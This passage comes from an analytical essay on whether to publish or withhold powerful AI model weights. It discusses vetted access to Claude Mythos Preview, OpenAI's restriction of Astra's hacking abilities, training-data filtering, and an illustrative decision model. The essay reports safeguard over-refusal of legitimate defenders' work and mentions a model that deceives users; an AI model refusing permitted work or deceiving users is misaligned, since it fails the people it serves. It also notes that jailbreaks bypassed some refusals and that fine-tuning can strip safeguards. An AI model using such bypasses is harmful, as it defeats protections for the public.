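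Delaying publication has a safety advantage, because a new open model adds little risk if equally capable ones already exist. However, the Manhattan Institute wants American models to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, as well as safe to publish and no threat to their developers' intellectual property. A model that beats everything available must be better at something, and evaluators would have to make sure that it was not better at hacking or designing viruses. For general-purpose models, these abilities may be hard to separate from the useful ones. The Manhattan Institute itself calls the acceptable zone narrow.

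The evaluators would also have to be willing to miss the scheduled date. Tse and colleagues argue that extra precautions should begin at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't correct a mistaken open release. A laboratory that needed its antitrust protection and customers who had planned around the schedule would press for quick approval, so it would be unwise to let the laboratories appoint the evaluators.

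Scheduled release would bring in outside debuggers late, because they would receive a model months after its developer had started running a better one. They might still find faults that the newer model shares, and the legal protection could help laboratories warn one another about such faults without publishing anything.

### Vetted access to Mythos Preview

Vetted access lets selected outsiders use or inspect a system while the developer keeps the weights. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview on these terms on 7 April 2026 because it feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that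 build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

The partners soon found many flaws. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare alone had found 2,000, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

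Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 6,202 reports of serious flaws. Security specialists checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as reported, so over a third of the checked reports were false or exaggerated. One of the real flaws, in an encryption library called wolfSSL that is used on billions of devices, would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website.

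Repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic's count probably missed some repairs, but several maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. If Anthropic had published the weights, many more people could have searched for flaws, but the same maintainers would have had to check the repairs.

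Project Glasswing shows that vetted outsiders can debug other people's software on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that they would debug the AI itself. A bank that uses Mythos to examine its payment system may never notice that the model deceives its users in some other situation. To find such problems, a developer would need to give access to people whose job is to study the model, and sometimes let them observe its internal activity or retrain it. They could do this on the developer's own machines, so the developer would not have to hand over a copy of the weights.

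The remaining danger is that someone misuses the access. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its account. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 39%, and with 200 it is 87%. Anthropic could close the account when it noticed, and the intruder would not have the weights. Anthropic would be in a much better position than Meta was after a single researcher's copy of LLaMA leaked, though an intruder might do a lot of damage in a few days.

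### The organisations left out

Most of the first partners were large American companies. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos in April. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, though Britain's AISI had. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that large American banks got access before European ones. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have access so that none would be at a disadvantage.

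Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers, at least 500 times as many as it had admitted to the project, would probably need such abilities to defend themselves.

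Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models in six to 12 months, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only ten weeks later. The first partners had a head start of just over four months, and the new ones had less.

Some of the excluded organisations benefited anyway. When a partner repairs a widely used library, everybody who installs the update is safer. This is a reason to choose the maintainers of common software first, as Anthropic did. But these repairs don't help a bank or a hospital that runs its own software, because nobody else will look for flaws in it.

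Access could also end suddenly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access to the preview after the American order in June, while early testers including Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept theirs.

### Restricting one ability of Astra

OpenAI applied vetting to one of GPT-6 Astra's abilities rather than to the whole model. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra "Critical" in hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. In a test based on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers. Under expert supervision, Astra also worked out how to take control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

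Ordinary customers would get Astra with safeguards that refuse hacking work. The full hacking abilities went first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that these included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing access programme for security work, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak Blue, one of two access levels that its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced. OpenAI forbids programme members to share or sell their access, or to test systems without the owner's permission.

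This arrangement delays fewer benefits than withholding the model, because a chemist or a translator doesn't need the hacking abilities. But it relies on safeguards that can distinguish attack from defence. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra itself refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past the model's own training, and OpenAI had to rely on separate filters and monitoring to catch those requests.

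The safeguards also stop people with good intentions. OpenAI warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had reported in August that the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders, as happened to Hugging Face during its emergency. OpenAI responded then by offering a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol to defenders it had vetted. When Astra came out, customers still waiting for access complained, and according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Sam Altman apologised and promised wider access soon.

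### Who should choose the outsiders?

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own testers, and neither is a disinterested judge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the Glasswing partners, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Their choices may still have been good, since large technology companies maintain much of the software that everyone depends on. But outsiders can't easily check those choices when a developer won't publish its list of testers.

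*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that auditors might hesitate to report unflattering results if the developer could revoke their early access to the model. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access instead. Such a board could admit a wider range of users, who would find more kinds of faults, and critics would not depend on the company they were criticising for access.

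Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told POLITICO he found it deeply concerning that companies were making these decisions instead of regulators. But a national government would not necessarily be neutral, as ENISA discovered in June. An international board might be fairer, but it would probably be slower. It would also have to be set up, and its members agreed on, before the next dangerous model exists, and four months is not long for that.

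### Weights that are harder to misuse

If a team publishes its weights, anyone can inspect and retrain the model, so the team doesn't have to choose which outsiders get access. It may still be able to leave out a dangerous ability by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons before training, so that the model would never learn the material. If developers instead train a finished model to refuse questions about biological weapons, the knowledge stays in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out again.

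The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. A simple filter first flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% passed. The strict version of the method discarded every flagged document, including a lot of ordinary biology. In the gentler version, a small language model read some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This two-step filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

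O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model got about half of them right, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The filtering still worked as a safeguard after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

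Ten times as much fine-tuning may still be affordable if the original amount was very small. By the rule of thumb for training, fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second could finish in under nine hours, which would cost about €15 at €1.70 an hour. For a model a hundred times larger, the cost would be about €1,500, a little more than Anthropic thought an experienced group would need to strip GLM-5.3. The filtered models withstood that much fine-tuning, so a successful attack would cost more, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

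An attacker may also find it easier to supply the dangerous information directly, for instance through a search tool, because the filtered models could still use it. O'Brien and colleagues partly countered this with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. But none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The models were also small and performed well below the best of their size, and a larger model might work out more from the harmless text that remained.

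Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for a whole field of science but not for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. A form of filtering that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering is also harder across many languages, and a developer may not discover a mistake until the end of an expensive training run.

Bengio and colleagues say careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but that society can't rely on prevention alone once weights are public. Stephen Casper co-led *Deep Ignorance* and was also a lead writer of both reviews, so their favorable assessment of filtering is not entirely independent of the original experiment. The reviews do report filtering's failures, and they had many other contributors.

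Filtering suits biology better than hacking. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts, which a developer can try to leave out. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at hacking to its general ability to understand and change complex software. Removing that ability would make the model useless for programming. The difficulty would be worse with a self-improving AI, because its most dangerous ability would be the one it was built for, designing better AI systems.

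## A calculation with all the parts

At the end of *Transparent AGI*, Ben Goertzel suggested drawing a decision tree for open and closed AGI, because so many of the factors depend on one another. The model below is a very small, illustrative version of such a tree, and all its inputs are invented. A real team couldn't use it to decide whether to publish, but it shows how large each consideration must be to change the answer.

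### Two formulas

Suppose a team is building a powerful AI system and means to launch it when it is ready. If the team publishes, its own version may contain a fatal fault, or somebody may make a disastrous copy. The chance of avoiding both is

(1 − p_o) × (1 − m)

If the team keeps the system private, a copy can do harm only if the secret gets out. But secrecy makes the work take longer, and a catastrophe from another source may happen in the meantime. The chance of avoiding disaster is then

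(1 − p_c) × (1 − Lm) × e^(−hT)

The letters have these meanings:

- p_o and p_c are the chances that a fatal fault remains in the team's own system, with public scrutiny (open) and without it (closed).
- m is the chance of a disastrous copy if outsiders have the system.
- L is the chance that the secret fails.
- h is the yearly risk of a catastrophe from other causes, which the finished AI would prevent.
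- T is the number of extra years that secrecy takes.

The formula for many holders gives m from the number of capable groups, N, and each group's chance of causing a disaster, q. The factor e^(−hT) is the earlier hT rule in a form that stays accurate when hT is large.

### The base case

Let public scrutiny cut the chance of a fatal fault from 10% to 6%. Secrecy takes three extra years, other causes add a risk of 1% a year, and the secret never fails. Each capable group has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. Keeping the system private then gives

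0.90 × e^(−0.03) = 87.3%

however many groups would like a copy. Publishing gives 0.94 × 0.999^N, which falls as the number of groups rises:

| Capable groups | Chance of avoiding disaster if published |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93.1% |
| 50 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 85.1% |
| 200 | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 34.6% |

Publishing is safer than withholding if there are fewer than about 73 groups. At that number, the chance of a disastrous copy is about 7%, which is just enough to cancel the benefits of better debugging and an earlier finish.

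When the secret never fails, the break-even number is

N = [ln((1 − p_o) / (1 − p_c)) + hT] / −ln(1 − q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term in the square brackets is 0.043 and measures the value of public debugging. The second is 0.03 and measures the value of the time saved. Each group uses up about 0.001 of this total, so debugging makes up for the danger from 43 groups and the saved time for another 30.

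### Changing one input at a time

| Change from the base case | Publishing is safer up to about |
|---|---|
| None | 73 groups |
| Secrecy causes no delay | 43 groups |
| The secret has a 50% chance of failing | 142 groups |
| Vetted testers cut p_c to 7% | 41 groups |
| Other causes add 7% a year instead of 1% | 253 groups |
| Each group's chance of a disaster is 0.01% | 735 groups |
| Each group's chance of a disaster is 1% | 7 groups |

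If secrecy causes no delay, the 30 groups' worth of saved time disappears and only the benefit of debugging remains. Saving time matters more when the outside danger is large. Yudkowsky's fears about nanotechnology implied a danger of roughly 7% a year, if its arrival meant extinction. At that rate, three years of delay are so dangerous that the team should publish even to 250 capable groups.

A 50% chance of a leak nearly doubles the break-even number because secrecy then prevents only half the danger from copies, while the team still faces all the delay and undiscovered faults. If a leak were certain, publishing would be better for any number of groups, since the copies would exist either way and only publication would bring the debuggers. The model assumes that a leak reaches as many capable groups as publication would, but a thief who kept the weights private would add only one.

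Vetted testers provide three-quarters of the reliability improvement that public scrutiny would, without adding anyone who could launch a copy. Publication would then save time but add only one more percentage point of reliability, enough to offset the risk from 11 groups. If the testers also cut the delay from three years to one, the break-even falls to about 21 groups.

The base case favors secrecy by assuming that a secret can last three extra years without failing. Even a team with perfect security might face a 1% chance each month that somebody publishes an equivalent system. Over three years, that adds up to a 30% chance that secrecy fails, which raises the break-even to about 104 groups. A longer delay makes secrecy more likely to fail before the project is finished, so L and T should normally rise together.

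### The value of a year's wait

The calculation so far assumes that the team knows how many capable groups there are. Suppose instead that the team thinks 20 and 200 are equally likely, and will learn which is right by investigating for a year. It would investigate during the first of the three years that secrecy takes anyway.

| Choice | If there are 20 groups | If there are 200 groups | Average |
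|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 92.1% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| Never publish | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Wait a year, then choose | 91.2% | 87.3% | 89.3% |

If there are only 20 groups, the team publishes a year late and loses about a point to the risk from other causes. If there are 200, it keeps the system private and avoids a mistake that would have lost ten points.

The gain exists because, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes, there is no "undo" function for a released model. If the team could recall every copy after discovering that there were 200 groups, it could publish now and correct the mistake later, provided nobody had done any harm yet. Bostrom notes in a footnote to his 2017 paper that if switching from closed to open is easier than switching back, a project that starts open may give up something important.

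Economists worked out the value of waiting in cases unrelated to AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer can build on now or later but can't restore. The OECD defines their "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the action is irreversible, its results are uncertain, and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting.

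*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives this value as the average result of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, minus the best average result of choosing beforehand. The value can't be negative, because someone with more information can always ignore it. In the example, it is 1.9 percentage points, the difference between 89.3% and 87.3% before rounding.

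Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, found a similar value for business investment. In his example, a firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now earns an expected $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises earns an expected $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. A firm that follows the usual rule of building whenever expected revenue exceeds cost would build now and give up that $86.

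Fisher argues that his value and the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed in their 1994 book are equivalent. They are equivalent only if holding back is also the best choice for someone who expects to learn nothing. Pindyck's firm would build at once if it expected to learn nothing. The information is worth $114 to the firm once it has decided to wait, but waiting costs about $27 in present value, which leaves the $86. In the AI example the two values are equal, because a team that expected to learn nothing would still keep the system private.

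### When waiting stops paying

Pindyck's firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting then exceeds the value of the information. He adds that a firm may be unable to wait when a competitor is about to enter the market. The AI team should likewise publish now if it is more than 92% sure that there are only 20 groups, or if other causes add more than about 3.8% a year to the risk. Waiting also has a smaller advantage if the secret could leak. With a 50% chance that secrecy fails, waiting is still best at 85.3%, compared with 84.5% for publishing now and 82.9% for never publishing.

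Waiting a year also helps only if the team's investigation is reliable enough. If the investigation gives the right answer 80% of the time, waiting yields 87.8%, only half a percentage point better than never publishing. If it is right less than about 74% of the time, the team should keep the system private whatever it finds, so investigating doesn't help. The need for reliability is a serious obstacle in practice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that existing evaluation methods don't yet give developers the confidence they need to decide to hold back.

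Some evidence suggests that experiments can help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. After forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk varied notably less. But people who read each other's forecasts may converge without becoming more accurate.

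Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive over time, whether or not anybody developed the land. But a developer may be able to learn some facts about an AI system, such as how many strangers will try to misuse it, only by releasing it. Waiting wouldn't reveal those facts, and a staged release like GPT-2's would reveal them only for a weaker system.

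### Groups that are not independent

The model treats each capable group's risk of causing a disaster as independent of the others'. In the earlier example of a shared danger, the system is equally likely to be harmless for every group or to give each a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster. Under that assumption, the break-even number rises only slightly, from 73 groups to 76.

The answer changes if the risk is more lopsided. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, and that if it is, each group has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The average risk per group is again 0.1%, but the chance of a disastrous copy can never exceed 5%. That is below the break-even of 7%, so under the model the team should publish to any number of groups. It would be better to find out whether the system is dangerous, since that alone would settle whether to publish.

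The model also treats faults in the original and dangers in the copies separately. But an impatient group may launch a faulty copy before public debuggers find the fault, in which case publication would bring less than the full improvement from 10% to 6%. Each group's chance of causing harm may also rise after release if later improvements make the system more capable, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns.

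### Disasters of different sizes

The formulas count all disasters equally, whether they kill 100,000 people or everyone. If the worst disaster a copy could cause were a tenth as bad as a fatal fault in the original, publishing would be better with up to roughly 700 groups, counting repeated disasters separately. If only copies could cause extinction, the team should accept far fewer groups than 73.

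The formulas also ignore ordinary deaths during the delay. Someone who counts only people alive today, and expects the AI to prevent nearly all deaths, can add the yearly death rate of 0.76% to h, which raises the break-even to about 96 groups.

### Rivals and defenders

Publishing may change what other developers do. If the holders of a published system race one another, as in the race model, each has a reason to cut its precautions. If that doubled each group's chance of a disaster, the break-even would halve to about 37. But a rival may overtake a team working in secret. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a careless rival launches during the three extra years, and a 30% chance that its system is fatally flawed. The private option then loses another 6% of its value, and the break-even rises to about 135.

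Goertzel thought a closed military AGI could start an arms race, which would raise the danger from rivals. He also thought a closed commercial AGI might anger the public enough for hackers to attack it, which would raise the chance of a leak. A realistic model would therefore make both risks depend on whether the team publishes or withholds its code.

A single figure for the chance of a leak also doesn't show who gets the system first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find a substitute, from opportunists, who mostly can't, and from the many defenders who maintain ordinary software. In its illustrative base case, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take about 1.4 years. After one year of secrecy, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute,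 but only 50% of defenders would. Release at that point would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers, but it would also help almost all the opportunists, which may matter more.

Two recent models favour a third option, in which defenders get the system before everybody else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that decides who gets a new AI model and when, after which an attacker and a defender race to exploit or repair software flaws. The defender gains only from having a better AI model than the attacker, so neither side gets ahead if the laboratory gives the new one to both or withholds it from both. This result agrees with the purpose of Project Glasswing. However, Landolt and colleagues took some of their inputs from a panel of language models standing in for human experts.

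In the small model, a year's head start that halved each group's chance of causing a disaster would raise the break-even number of groups from 73 to about 127, after subtracting the risk from the extra year. The head start works only if defenders use it. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to install their protection, while attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year window would then succeed 11% of the time, and so would an endless one.

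### Concentrated power

The model omits the danger that secrecy leaves one company or government in control. One way to include it is to assume that secrecy brings a 10% chance of permanent rule by one group, that such rule is half as bad as extinction, and that publication would prevent it. The private option then loses 5% of its value, and the break-even point rises from 73 groups to about 125.

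The assumption that publication prevents concentration is doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that open weights could increase or reduce market concentration, depending partly on how openly a developer releases the model and how much competition it faces. If publication cut the 10% only to 5% instead of to zero, it would be worth about half as much.

### Inputs nobody has measured

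Commey's model is more detailed than this one and compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. In the base case, early access does best, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. To test how much this result depended on the inputs, Commey reran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of them. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%.

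These percentages depend on the ranges of values Commey allowed, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access won 7.7% of the time with the narrowest ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. Assumptions about the benefits of access and the dangers of a controlled system affected the ranking at least as much as assumptions about how quickly attackers found substitutes. Commey lists six quantities that have not been measured, including the number of attackers whom only a public release would enable and the time defenders need to turn access into working protection.

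Expert estimates can stand in for measurements. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) collected estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the study questioned 46 experts and 22 forecasters with good records. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The second estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep the weights of leading models private and guard the models against being tricked, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

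The difference of 0.85 points a year can't be used as the danger of publishing, because the survey combined private weights with two other measures and we can't tell how much of the reduction came from secrecy. An epidemic of that size is also far from extinction. And most of the experts got an easier question wrong. They expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, three months before the study came out.
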